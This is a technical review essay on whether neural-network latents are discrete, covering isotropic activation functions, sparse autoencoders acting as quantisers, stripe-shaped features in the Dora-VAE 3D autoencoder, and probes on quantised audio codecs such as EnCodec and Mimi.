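Part of the explanation may be that raw pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so all images lie on the same side of the origin. Bird showed that such data can form clumps along diagonals even under a random, untrained encoder. When he repeated many of the experiments with each pixel standardised, the beams remained but were usually more diffuse. The same control can't reveal clusters away from the planes. The comparison gives clear evidence that isotropic networks don't favour the axes, and weaker evidence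 that their latents are smooth. Measuring the angles between pairs of latents would test smoothness better, because it doesn't require choosing axes.

A nearly empty plot is ambiguous for a similar reason. If all 18 coordinates of a latent are equally large, only a third of its length lies in any one plane, so the latent never passes the threshold. Bird interprets several nearly empty plots from standard tanh as tight clusters of such latents. That may be right, but latents spread thinly over many directions would also leave the plot nearly empty.

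The word "quantised" is misleading for the latents before the first activation function. Up to that point the encoder only multiplies and adds, so it can rotate, stretch or flatten a continuous cloud of images but can't split it into separate clusters. Stretching alone can produce beams. Suppose the data fill a square evenly, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. About 9 percent of the points lie within 10° of the horizontal axis. If the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by ten, 72 percent lie within that angle, even though the points fill a rectangle with no gaps.

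An overlaid plot could show this kind of stretched cloud as a cross, because the same axis is horizontal in some planes and vertical in others. Bird attributes the dark centre of his plots to the threshold, which few latents near the origin pass, so the centre is not a gap between clusters. For this layer, the experiments show only that training with standard tanh stretches or turns the latents to suit the axes. Later layers come after a non-linear function and could contain separate clusters, but the plots would have to rule out stretching there too.

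### Discrete directions and discrete points

Even if the latents formed perfectly narrow beams, they would not be discrete in the same way as the latents of a VQ-VAE, because beams limit latents to a finite number of directions but let their length vary continuously. With 18 axes, each with a positive and a negative side, there are 36 beams containing infinitely many possible latents, while a codebook with 36 codes can produce only 36.

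The usual tools suit this kind of discreteness well. As the weight a of a feature direction d grows from zero, the points ad form exactly such a beam. An SAE with 36 dictionary vectors and one active feature at a time could reconstruct every point on the beams. The choice of active feature would identify the beam, and the feature's magnitude would give the length. A linear probe could also separate any one beam from the others, since only that beam has a large value of the right sign on its axis.

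Real latents can't lie exactly on the beams, because each image would then be reduced to a choice of beam and a single number. With raw pixel values, Bird found that standard tanh networks often reconstructed images about as well as isotropic ones, so the smaller coordinates must still contain useful information, which an SAE that recovered only the beams would miss.

A latent's length may also matter less than it seems to. After standard tanh, a coordinate of 3 becomes 0.995 and a coordinate of 6 becomes 0.99999. Doubling the coordinate therefore makes almost no difference to the decoder, whereas moving it from −1 to 1 changes the tanh output by 1.52. If training makes the latents long enough, the decoder can receive a nearly two-valued signal from a continuous beam, and a feature's magnitude would be a poor predictor of its effect. Bird's plots show latents growing during training, but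 testing for this saturation would require moving along a beam and measuring the decoder's output. Leaky-ReLU doesn't flatten out, so its beams shouldn't have this problem.

Bird also speculates that a small change could push a latent into a gap between clusters, with unpredictable results. He did not test this, and his plots can't show abrupt responses like those Miao and colleagues found in the decoder of a 3D autoencoder.

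He is more worried about interpreting networks without beams. He warns that, because current tools rely on separable clusters, smoother isotropic networks could be harder to audit, and that somebody could even choose them for that reason. The warning is most convincing for methods that examine one neuron at a time, because individual neurons have no special role in an isotropic network. A linear probe doesn't need special neurons, since rotating the latents and the probe together leaves its outputs unchanged. SAEs don't need them either, but may split a smooth curve across many features, as they did with the manifolds in language models.

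Isotropic networks also have an advantage that ordinary ones lack. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses the fact that an isotropic function f gives the same result whether one rotates a vector before or after applying it:

f(Rz) = R f(z)

Because R can be any rotation, a researcher can rotate a layer's latents and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the network computes. One choice of rotation simplifies the connections between two layers so that each neuron connects to only one other, with the connections ordered by strength. Another choice, which Bird suggests for interpretation, uses independent component analysis to look for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The axes would then come from the data instead of the activation function, but they would be only as meaningful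 as the components the analysis finds.

### Whether clustering makes reconstruction worse

Bird suspects that gathering latents around a few directions discards information. He compared the reconstruction errors of networks with standard and isotropic activation functions on unseen images, running each design five times, and presents the results as training curves. With standardised pixels, isotropic tanh had a lower error than standard tanh in every CIFAR network he tried. On the handwritten digits, it did better in all but one network, which had 32 latent neurons and three extra layers. With raw CIFAR pixels, the results were mixed. In one network with 32 neurons and two extra layers, standard tanh on raw pixels had the lowest error of the four combinations of tanh version and pixel preparation. Isotropic Leaky-ReLU outperformed the standard version by a wide margin in every test.

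These results don't show that clustering is the cause, because the two kinds of function differ in more than their treatment of the axes. Consider a latent whose 18 coordinates are all 0.5. Standard tanh shortens it by about 8 percent, but isotropic tanh shortens it by 54 percent because it acts on the total length of 2.12. The networks may therefore learn differently even if their latents are equally clustered. Comparing networks with the same activation function and different amounts of clustering could isolate the effect of clustering. Bird describes the results as preliminary and the isotropic functions as unoptimised placeholders.

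### Evidence beyond Bird's networks

Bird's results are consistent across many small networks, but nobody else appears to have replicated or refuted them. The closest independent evidence is in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which studied networks that classify CIFAR images. The study applied a random rotation inside a network and retrained it, but the network did not recover, and its accuracy fell considerably. Neuron axes therefore matter in larger, convolutional networks too, as Bird's argument requires. But a network can depend on its axes without its latents forming clusters, and the study did not test for clusters. It also found that networks trained from different starting points used very different sets of neurons, so even if latents gather around the axes in every network, the same axis may not have the same meaning in two networks.

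One language-model result is weak evidence against Bird's claim. *MemCode* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that quantises the latents of T5, a language model whose encoder turns text into vectors. In a plot, the latents were diffuse, with soft boundaries between topics, but they formed tighter, better separated groups after training with an added term that pulls them towards the codes. Ordinary training had evidently not produced obvious clusters of meaning in this model. However, a plot of topics can't show whether the latents favour particular neuron axes, so it does not test the claim directly.

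Predictions are harder for the autoencoders behind current image and sound generators. Bird's networks had at most 32 neurons in each latent layer, and he deliberately left out convolutions, normalisation and other components that might themselves favour particular axes. He expects these components to interact in complicated ways, and considers transformers, the architecture of most language models, the hardest case to predict. His results are a good reason to check whether a model's latents favour its neuron axes, but they don't show how many practical autoencoders have clustered latents.

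## Whether discreteness lies in the model or in the sparse autoencoder

Bird looked for clusters by plotting the latents of small networks directly. The most detailed evidence from a full-sized autoencoder without a quantiser comes from Miao and colleagues, who applied an SAE to a 3D autoencoder and concluded that its features behave like discrete states. But an SAE sorts any set of vectors by which of its features are active, even if the vectors vary smoothly. Some or all of the discreteness could therefore come from the SAE.

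### How a sparse autoencoder groups vectors

A TopK SAE with one active feature, whose weight is fixed at 1, matches a vector quantiser exactly if it also chooses the nearest entry. Its encoder computes only a linear score for each dictionary vector, but that is enough, as expanding the squared distance shows:

‖h − dᵢ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2(dᵢ·h − ½‖dᵢ‖²)

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every i, so the nearest dictionary vector is the one with the highest value of dᵢ·h − ½‖dᵢ‖². An encoder that uses the dictionary vectors as its weights and −½‖dᵢ‖² as its biases computes this score. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and colleagues) describes clustering as an extreme case of sparse coding, in which each sample is represented by one vector with a coefficient of 1.

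Trained SAEs can have other biases and more active features. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) proved in *SplInterp* that a TopK SAE always divides the space into a power diagram, a partition like the cells of a codebook except that each centre also has a number that enlarges or shrinks its cell. Within a cell, the same features stay active and the reconstruction varies smoothly, but it can jump at the borders.

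If the single weight is free to vary, the SAE groups vectors by direction instead of distance. *Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian cloud of points. Five cluster centres divide the cloud into cells, while five dictionary vectors divide it into wedges that meet at the origin. Both methods return five groups even though the cloud has no clusters.

Grouping by direction can also merge real clusters. Suppose the data form tight clusters at (1, 1), (4, 4) and (4, 0). The first two lie in the same direction from the origin, so one feature can cover both, with magnitudes of about 1.4 and 5.7. Anyone who looked only at which feature was active would count two clusters. But if the SAE learned an offset of (2, 1), the three clusters would lie in different directions from that offset and could each have their own feature.

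The free weight makes the reconstruction more accurate. Budd and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 points from three clusters. The error was lower than with k-means, which replaces each point with its cluster's centre, but higher than with k-means plus a separate line through each cluster to describe how its points vary.

A good reconstruction from one active feature doesn't show that the data are clustered. According to *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022), if the data are spread evenly, a dictionary of randomly chosen data points works well enough without any learning.

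When clusters exist, an SAE can find them under favourable conditions. One experiment, described on an online forum, used artificial points that were visibly clustered in a plane. An SAE could do little with the two raw coordinates, so the experimenter replaced each point with 100 numbers measuring its closeness to fixed anchor points. With k = 1 and as many features as clusters, the SAE typically separated five round clusters, or ten oval ones, almost perfectly. It struggled with a grid of 18 clusters, and it split lollipop shapes into disc and stick at the wrong place. When the experimenter varied the number of features, the error stopped falling at the true number of clusters on only the easiest of the four datasets, so the SAE was a poor guide to how many clusters there were.

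### Clusters that an SAE misses or invents

The design of the SAE also affects which clusters it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this on two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could separate the outer clusters from the rest, but not the inner ones. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. Standard and threshold SAEs scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one, because each of their features is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. TopK SAEs did moderately badly on both.

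In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could activate more features for clusters with more dimensions, and did better.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE that scores each feature by the distance from the input to a learned prototype. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, some of its features matched classes of photograph perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE was the best design at finding real clusters, but it sometimes split a single synthetic cluster into two, so its features can suggest clusters that aren't in the data. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that it can become too specialised.

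Miao and colleagues used the BatchTopK variant, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of latents instead of a fixed number for each latent. This amounts to a single cut-off for the batch, so each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, as in a threshold SAE.

### Stripes in a 3D autoencoder

They studied Dora-VAE, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Dora* for systems that generate 3D shapes. It is trained with extra points sampled near sharp edges to preserve fine detail. The encoder receives a cloud of points from an object's surface, selects a subset spread over the object, and computes a latent of 64 numbers for each selected point, using information from the whole cloud. The decoder then predicts the occupancy of any given location in space, meaning whether it is inside the object.

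Miao and colleagues encoded 53,000 objects with 4,096 latents each, about 217 million latents in all. Their SAE had 512 features, with an average of eight active per latent. Each latent belongs to a known point on the object, so they could colour the points by a feature's activation to see where that feature was active.

Most features were active within a band along one axis and inactive elsewhere, and some had several bands at intervals. Others responded to edges or to smooth surfaces facing a particular way, and a few had no obvious meaning. Miao and colleagues had expected position to need only three continuous features, one for each axis, plus others for extra precision. They concluded that the model represents position as a set of regions, and that each feature is essentially on or off.

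They also changed the latents to test whether the features affect the output. One feature was active mainly towards the positive end of the z-axis. As they removed it, parts of the object vanished from that end and appeared nearer the middle, without sliding between the two. In another test, they replaced each activation of one feature with an equal activation of a second feature that marked a different region of the y-axis. A cobblestone path moved to the new region and kept its shape. These results show that the features are more than a by-product of nearby points having similar latents.

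### How a smooth coordinate produces stripes

Stripes do not require discrete latents. Suppose a point's position x, between 0 and 1, appears in the latent as

z = (cos 6πx, sin 6πx)

As x increases from 0 to 1, the latent moves smoothly around a circle three times. A feature that is active when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 is active within 0.056 of x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The feature forms evenly spaced stripes with sharp edges when plotted on the object, even though the latent changes continuously.

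The form of Dora-VAE's input makes such circles likely. The model applies a positional encoding to the points' coordinates before the encoder processes them, and these encodings usually consist of sines and cosines at several frequencies. Miao and colleagues notice that the stripes resemble a positional encoding, but they compare them to a binary one, in which each digit is 0 or 1. A sinusoidal encoding would produce similar stripes from smooth values.

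If position ran along a straight line in the latent space, a flat boundary would cut the line once, and each feature would be active from that point to one end. A band in the middle requires the latents to follow a curve or vary with position in some other non-linear way. The stripes are therefore good evidence against three straight position features, but an SAE tiling a smooth curve would also produce them.

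In language models, the shape of the tiles depends on the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the circle for days of the week and coloured each point by its most active SAE feature. TopK SAEs divided the space into wedges, while standard SAEs divided it along flat boundaries. The activations were the same, so the difference in shape must come from the SAEs.

### Removing a feature by degrees

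Miao and colleagues' other evidence is less dependent on how the features look. For each object they chose 16 features at random, favouring common ones, and removed each in steps of 5 percent:

z′ = z − t·a·d

Here d is the feature's dictionary vector, a its activation on that latent, and t the share removed, from 0 to 1. They edited the original latents rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors did not enter the decoder. After each step they decoded the object and measured the mean squared error, for 848,000 ablations in total. They then rescaled each error curve to run from 0 to 1 and defined the transition point as the value of t where the curve crossed 0.5.

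The curves were roughly S-shaped, especially when the ablation caused a large total rise in error. In those cases, the intermediate errors clustered near the starting and final values, and the steepest step stood out more from the rest.

The slow start is weak evidence, because Miao and colleagues compare the curves with a straight line, which squared error would not follow even if the decoder were perfectly linear. If the error starts at zero, a linear decoder's output moves away from the correct one in proportion to t, the fraction of the feature removed, so the squared error grows as t². It reaches only 6 percent of its final value when a quarter of the feature is gone, and half at t ≈ 0.71. On this curve, the steepest of the 20 steps is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average step.

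The end of the curve is more informative, because t² is steepest there but the measured curves flatten out. The high-impact transition points also centre on about 0.5, well before 0.71. An initial reconstruction error could move the transition earlier if it pointed in the same direction as the change. With a linear decoder, though, the transition would stay above 0.5 and the curve still wouldn't flatten, so something in the decoder or its output must be non-linear.

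One candidate is the occupancy output. Suppose the decoder computes a score for each location and converts it with a logistic function into an occupancy between 0 and 1. For a location inside the object, let the score fall from 4 to −4 in proportion to the share of the feature removed. The squared error then rises as follows:

| Share of feature removed | Error with a linear decoder | Error with an occupancy output |
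|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 75% | 56% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is S-shaped, with its transition at 0.60, even though the score falls at a constant rate. The curve flattens because once a location is completely wrong, it can't get worse. This would still be a state-like response, since the output switches. But any sufficiently large change to the latents would produce it, whatever the direction, so it wouldn't show that the SAE's features are the model's own on/off states.

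The random noise in variational training could also contribute to the slow start, because it trains the decoder to give similar output after small changes in any direction.

The vanishing and reappearing shapes have a similar explanation. Removing a feature moves the latent in a straight line, so if positions lie on a curve, the latent leaves it. In the circle example, the latents for x = 0 and x = 1/6 are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their midpoint, (0, 0), isn't the latent of any position. A shape could fade out in one place and appear in another as the latent moves along this line, yet slide smoothly if the latent followed the circle.

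### Explanations from training

Miao and colleagues explain the discreteness by how the encoder learns. They write a latent as a sum of features, z = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where eⱼ is the direction of feature j and αⱼ its strength. When training changes the encoder slightly, the latent changes by

Δz ≈ Σ (Δαⱼ·eⱼ + αⱼ·Δeⱼ)

In the second term, any change to a feature's direction is multiplied by the feature's strength, so inputs on which the feature is strong have the most influence on what it comes to represent. Miao and colleagues suspect that a feature that at first increases steadily along an axis gradually specialises in the positions where it is strongest, until it represents only those positions.

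The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Fitting a straight line through the origin also gives distant points more influence than near ones, and the result is still a straight line. The argument also isn't specific to 3D shapes, so if it held, autoencoders in general would have discrete features. Miao and colleagues call it a possible explanation, and they haven't tested it by following features during training.

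They apply the same reasoning to the transition points. High-impact ablations have one peak, near t = 0.5, while low-impact ablations have two, one on each side of the centre. For any single feature, however, the low-impact transitions have only one peak, which comes early for some features and late for others.

To explain the high-impact peak, they argue that the error changes fastest near the transition, so training pushes a feature's on and off values away from it in opposite directions. If the two pushes are about equally strong, the transition ends up halfway between the two values. This argument assumes that the feature already has on and off values, so it can't be evidence that they exist.

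Models can store more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. To explain the two low-impact peaks, Miao and colleagues speculate that the model directs this interference towards whichever features matter least for the current object. The interference would raise or lower those features' strengths and so shift their transitions.

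The occupancy example suggests a simpler explanation for both peaks, which doesn't require any redistribution of interference. If the score starts at 4 and falls by 16, 8 or 4, the transition comes at 0.31, 0.60 or 0.85. The smallest fall only just reaches the border between inside and outside, so its transition is late and its final error is about a quarter as large as the others. Early low-impact transitions could come from features that affect only a few locations near the surface, where scores start close to the border. For example, a score that starts at 1 and falls by 8 has its transition at 0.25. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Dora-VAE.

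Miao and colleagues tested whether the shifted transitions might be an artefact of the SAE. They reasoned that the SAE might misjudge a feature's strength in a way that correlated with low impact, and that the most likely causes were the feature's average activation and the number of latents it was active on. For each of 150 features, they measured how much impact and these two variables each helped to predict the transition point. Impact accounted for 19 percent of the variation on average, compared with 4 percent for average activation and 3 percent for the number of latents. They concluded that the SAE was not responsible for the shifts.

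This test addresses only a narrow kind of artefact. Impact and transition point come from the same error curve, so we should expect some relationship between them, as in the occupancy example. The test also takes the features as given, so it can't show whether the SAE divided a smooth coordinate into stripes.

### Reading a striped feature

Whatever the cause of the stripes, an active feature means that a point is in a particular stripe. As with the arcs in the clock example, a larger activation means that the point is closer to the stripe's centre, but doesn't show which side it is on. A probe would therefore fail to predict position from this one feature, but could succeed with several overlapping features.

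Interventions need to change accordingly. Increasing a striped feature is unlikely to push a shape further along the axis, but replacing it with the feature for another region moved the cobblestone path.

If the model has discrete states, its latent may not contain a point's position within a stripe. But if the SAE has cut up a smooth curve, the latent still contains that position, either in the magnitudes of neighbouring features or in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The unreconstructed part was considerable, with a relative error of 0.36 at eight active features and 0.19 at sixteen.

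### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest check would be for Miao and colleagues to use their existing data to plot a feature's activation on each latent against the point's coordinate. A discrete feature's activation should jump to a plateau at the edge of its stripe, while the activation of a feature that tiles a smooth curve should rise gradually to a peak and fall again. Their plots of average activation per object can't distinguish these two patterns.

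Another control is an SAE that has learned as little as possible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping either the encoder's weights or the dictionary vectors at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A feature can therefore look sensible and affect the output even if the SAE hasn't found the model's own units, though this doesn't mean that trained features are meaningless. If a random encoder also produced clean stripes on Dora-VAE, the stripes would come from how the latents vary with position.

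Korznikov and colleagues also give a reason for caution about BatchTopK. They built artificial data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, all equally common. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the features, while TopK found 99.9 percent of them. Their task was harder than that of Miao and colleagues because their dictionaries were 32 times as large as the number of dimensions, compared with eight times.

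Comparing SAEs of different sizes would also help. If the stripes are states of the model, their borders should stay in place as the dictionary grows, whereas tiles should narrow or move. Miao and colleagues trained SAEs with 256, 512 and 1,024 features and with k set to 4, 8 and 16, but they reported summary scores, not the stripes. For one score, the agreement between SAEs trained separately on different parts of the data, they rotated one dictionary to fit another as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired vectors. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew, and they suspect this is because position can be tiled in many ways.

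The scores are, however, almost exactly what unrelated dictionaries would give. For n random vectors of length one in 64 dimensions, paired in arbitrary order, the best rotation produces an average similarity of about 0.85 × √(64/n):

| Features in the SAE | Reported agreement, k = 8 | Expected for random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.421 | 0.42 |
| 512 | 0.297 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.208 | 0.21 |

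Separately trained SAEs list their features in different orders, so the likely reason is that the comparison rotated the dictionaries without first matching their features. If so, the scores don't show whether the SAEs found the same stripes. Matching each feature to its closest counterpart, without rotation, would be a better test because all the SAEs describe the same latent space.

The most direct controls do not use the SAE. One repeats the ablations with random directions, scaled to cause the same total rise in error. If those curves are equally S-shaped, the shape comes from the decoder or the error measure, not from the features. Measuring the decoder's score before converting it to occupancy would show which of the two is responsible.

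Another test is to move an object through space in small, equal steps, encode it each time, and measure how far the latents move at each step. Long stretches with little movement, separated by sudden jumps, would show that the model itself has discrete states. If the latents move by similar amounts throughout, the encoder represents position smoothly and the SAE has added the boundaries.

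## What sparse autoencoders and probes recover from quantised audio codecs

Neural audio codecs are autoencoders that compress sound, often so that a language model can process it. Most contain a quantiser, so their latents are discrete by design, whereas in Dora-VAE the discreteness could come from either the model or the SAE. Several groups have applied SAEs and probes to these codecs, which gives a fairly direct test of how well these tools work under hard discreteness.

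### A latent made of eight codes

A single codebook would have to be enormous to describe sound well, so most codecs use residual vector quantisation (RVQ), which applies several small codebooks in turn. The quantiser finds the code nearest to the latent z, subtracts it, and uses the next codebook to approximate what remains:

r₁ = z

qₛ = the code in codebook s nearest to rₛ

rₛ₊₁ = rₛ − qₛ

The decoder receives the sum of the chosen codes, q₁ + q₂ + …, with one code from each stage.

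*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, one of the most widely used codecs. Its 24 kHz version produces 75 latents per second, and each codebook has 1,024 codes, so each choice of code takes 10 bits. *HARP* (2026) gives the bitrate as the number of stages times the bits per code times the latents per second, so EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second has 6,000 / (10 × 75) = 8 stages. Each latent has 128 coordinates, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023), so the 8,192 codes in the eight codebooks lie in a 128-dimensional space. Choosing one code from each codebook allows 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴.

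If we put all the codes in one list, every latent that reaches the decoder has the form

ẑ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂d₈₁₉₂

where eight of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0. This is a sparse linear combination, the form in which an SAE reconstructs its input. An SAE with 8,192 dictionary vectors and k = 8 could in principle use the codes as its dictionary and make no error at all. So the quantiser produces exactly the additive structure that SAEs assume, and nothing about its discreteness conflicts with them.

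Some codecs modify this scheme. In Mimi, which processes speech for the dialogue model Moshi, the first codebook and the residual stack both start from the original latent, as *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) explains. The later codes can therefore repeat information from the first, though the decoder still receives the sum of the two outputs.

### Why an SAE may miss the codes

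A dictionary that fits is not enough, because the SAE's encoder also has to work out which codes went into a sum. RVQ finds them one after another, whereas an SAE computes all its scores at once, and each score is a linear function of the latent. Suppose the first codebook contains (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). There are four possible sums:

| First code | Second code | Sum |
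|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 5) |

All four sums lie on one straight line, and the second-stage code alternates along it. Along a line, a linear score can cross a threshold only once, and one linear score can overtake another only once. So neither a threshold SAE nor a TopK SAE can give each second-stage code a feature that is active exactly where that code is used.

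An SAE can still reconstruct these sums perfectly from just two dictionary vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 5 and 0, 4 and 1, and so on. These weights contain information that the quantiser encoded in its choice of codes. The SAE has found none of the first-stage codes, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE has recovered a codebook.

The sums don't determine the codes. Adding (1, 1) to both first-stage codes and subtracting it from both second-stage codes changes all four codes but leaves every sum the same.

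A linear encoder can separate codes more easily in a space with more dimensions, but EnCodec has 64 times as many codes as dimensions. The SAEs trained on it clearly learned something other than one feature per code. In one study, described below, the dictionaries had at most 2,560 vectors, too few for 8,192 codes. In another, at least 5 percent of the features were active at a time, which is over 100 in the smallest dictionary and about 800 in the largest, while EnCodec uses at most 32 codes per latent.

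Finding the codes might not help much, because codes need not correspond to concepts. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, measured distances between recorded words in four codecs, adding the stages one by one. Words that sound alike, such as "accept" and "except", were closer together than words with similar meanings, such as "big" and "large". In EnCodec and DAC, another general-purpose codec, synonyms were often as far apart as random pairs of words.

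Speaker traits aren't confined to particular stages either. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) decoded speech from only the first few codebooks of 17 codecs and ran trait classifiers on the result. They counted the codebooks needed for the classifiers' agreement with their predictions on the original audio to reach 90 percent of its value with all codebooks. The speaker's sex needed the fewest on average, and age and voice quality the most. Laughter needed about 20 percent of the codebooks, and coughs and sneezes 50 to 60 percent. Because the threshold is relative to each codec's own final value, a trait can reach it with few codebooks even in a codec that preserves the trait badly.

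### The most a probe can learn from one code

A probe that sees a single code can do no better than a lookup table. All frames (time steps) with the same code look identical to it, so it must give them all the same answer, and the best answer is whichever label is commonest for that code. The highest possible accuracy is

the sum over codes c of P(c) × (the largest P(y | c) over labels y)

For example, suppose a codebook has three codes and we want to tell vowels from consonants in 100 frames:

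| Code | Vowels | Consonants | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | Vowel | 45 |
| B | 12 | 18 | Consonant | 18 |
| C | 3 | 17 | Consonant | 17 |

No probe can score above 80 percent on this code, even with a deeper network or a better optimiser. A linear probe that scores 78 percent has therefore recovered nearly everything that can be recovered from the code, while a probe with the same score on a continuous latent might miss a lot.

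The ceiling depends on the codec. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, matched the codes in Mimi's first codebook to phonemes (the distinct speech sounds of a language). On average, a code's most common phoneme accounted for 89 percent of its occurrences. The ceiling is this average weighted by how often each code occurs, so it is probably similar.

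That figure makes the codebook look better than it is, however. The recordings covered two sentences, each read by 55 to 58 speakers, and each sentence had about 2,000 frames divided among about 200 codes. A code that occurs only once always matches its most common phoneme perfectly. Saloev and colleagues measured this kind of inflation with a second score, the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that the code removes. The score was 0.84 for the original codes. After they shuffled the codes at random, the true value was zero, but the score was still 0.22 for one sentence and 0.29 for the other.

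All the speakers also read the same words, so a code that responds to a neighbouring sound appears to identify the phoneme itself. Each Mimi code covers 80 milliseconds, about the length of an average phoneme, and often overlaps two. Saloev and colleagues found that, for phonemes such as /s/ and /g/, the two sentences had almost no codes in common. A lookup table made from one sentence would therefore fail to recognise /s/ in the other. They conclude that the codes represent a sound in its context, with about six alternative codes for each phoneme. This interpretation is reasonable, and it means the ceiling for new sentences is unknown.

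BigCodec, at the other extreme, has a single large codebook. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (Sadok, Hauret and Bavu, 2025) compared its codes with 100 units from HuBERT, a speech model whose units roughly follow speech sounds. On average, a code's most common unit accounted for only 8 percent of its occurrences. But a transformer trained to predict the units from whole sequences of BigCodec codes was right 74 percent of the time. Most of the information about speech sounds in BigCodec evidently lies in combinations of neighbouring codes, so a researcher who probed only single codes would miss most of it.

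### When a linear probe is only a lookup table

Linear probes are supposed to be informative because they are weak: if a flat boundary separates two classes, the network must have arranged them conveniently. On a small codebook this reasoning can fail. Suppose n codes in d dimensions are in general position, which here means that none of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. If n is at most d + 1, then for any numbers y₁, …, yₙ there are weights w and a constant b such that

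w·cᵢ + b = yᵢ for every code cᵢ

If appending a 1 to each of n codes gives linearly independent vectors, a linear function can take any values on those vectors. Setting the values to 1 for the codes in one class and −1 for the others gives a perfect linear classifier, however the codes are split into two classes. In a plane, this works for any three codes that form a triangle, but not for the four corners of a square, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

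SpeechTokenizer is a codec whose first codebook is trained to imitate HuBERT. Its bitrate implies 1,024 codes per codebook, and its latents have 1,024 dimensions. Because there are no more codes than dimensions, a linear probe on one codebook can separate any set of codes from the rest, even a random set, if the codes are in general position. The probe can then always reach the highest accuracy the codes allow, so this accuracy is not evidence that the latents encode the concept as a direction.

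EnCodec has 1,024 codes per stage in 128 dimensions, far too many for a linear probe to fit every possible labelling. Mimi's 2,048 codes in 256 dimensions are also far too many if the data use most of them, but the recordings of Saloev and colleagues used about 200, few enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling. Having many dimensions doesn't always make this possible. The codec in *Reconstruct! Don't Encode* (2026) looks up its codes in a 16-dimensional projection, an approach it adopts from DAC. However many dimensions the codes have afterwards, they lie in a flat of at most 16 dimensions, so no more than 17 of them can be in general position.

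Two controls would show whether the arrangement of the codes matters. The first shuffles the labels among the codes and retrains the probe. If the probe does as well as before relative to the new ceiling, it is working as a lookup table. The second trains the probe on some of the codes and tests it on the rest. A lookup table has no entries for the held-out codes, so the probe can succeed on them only if it has learned a real direction.

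The sum of all stages, by contrast, can take far more values than it has dimensions. A linear probe on the sum gives the score w·q₁ + w·q₂ + …, so each stage adds its own contribution regardless of the others. The probe will therefore miss a property that depends on a particular pairing of codes, as the second code in the four-sum example does.

### Averaging over time

Many codec studies average the latents over a word or a whole recording instead of probing single frames, which removes most of the discreteness they might otherwise have tested. If a codec's only codes were 0 and 1, the average over five seconds at EnCodec's frame rate (375 frames) could take 376 values, spaced 0.0027 apart. With 1,024 codes per stage and eight stages, the averages are effectively continuous.

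Averaging also removes the sparsity. A single EnCodec latent at 6 kilobits per second is the sum of eight codes, but the average of 375 latents combines 3,000 choices of code. An SAE that recovered the codes perfectly would need hundreds or thousands of active features, each weighted by the share of frames that use its code.

A probe that uses many frames can exceed the ceiling for single codes, because small differences in how often codes occur add up. If speakers with one accent use a certain code in 55 percent of frames and speakers with another use it in 45 percent, a probe judging from one frame is right 55 percent of the time. Counting the code over 375 frames would raise this to about 97 percent if frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller, though it can still be large. Sadok and colleagues found that latents averaged over a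 recording clustered by speaker. In SpeechTokenizer, the clusters were barely visible in the first stage and clearest in the fourth. These are clusters of averages, so they are unrelated to the gaps between codes.

Averaging also discards the order of the frames. A voice that rises in pitch and one that falls can have the same average, so a failed probe on averages doesn't show that the codec lost the melody.

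### Pitch, loudness and timbre

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to two quantised codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and to the continuous-latent VAE that the music generator DiffRhythm uses. Their SAEs had between 2,048 and 16,384 features, used a penalty on the sum of the activations instead of TopK, and rescaled each set of activations to a standard size. They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict pitch in 66 steps, and loudness and timbre in 20 steps each. For timbre, they used a simple measure of a sound's brightness.

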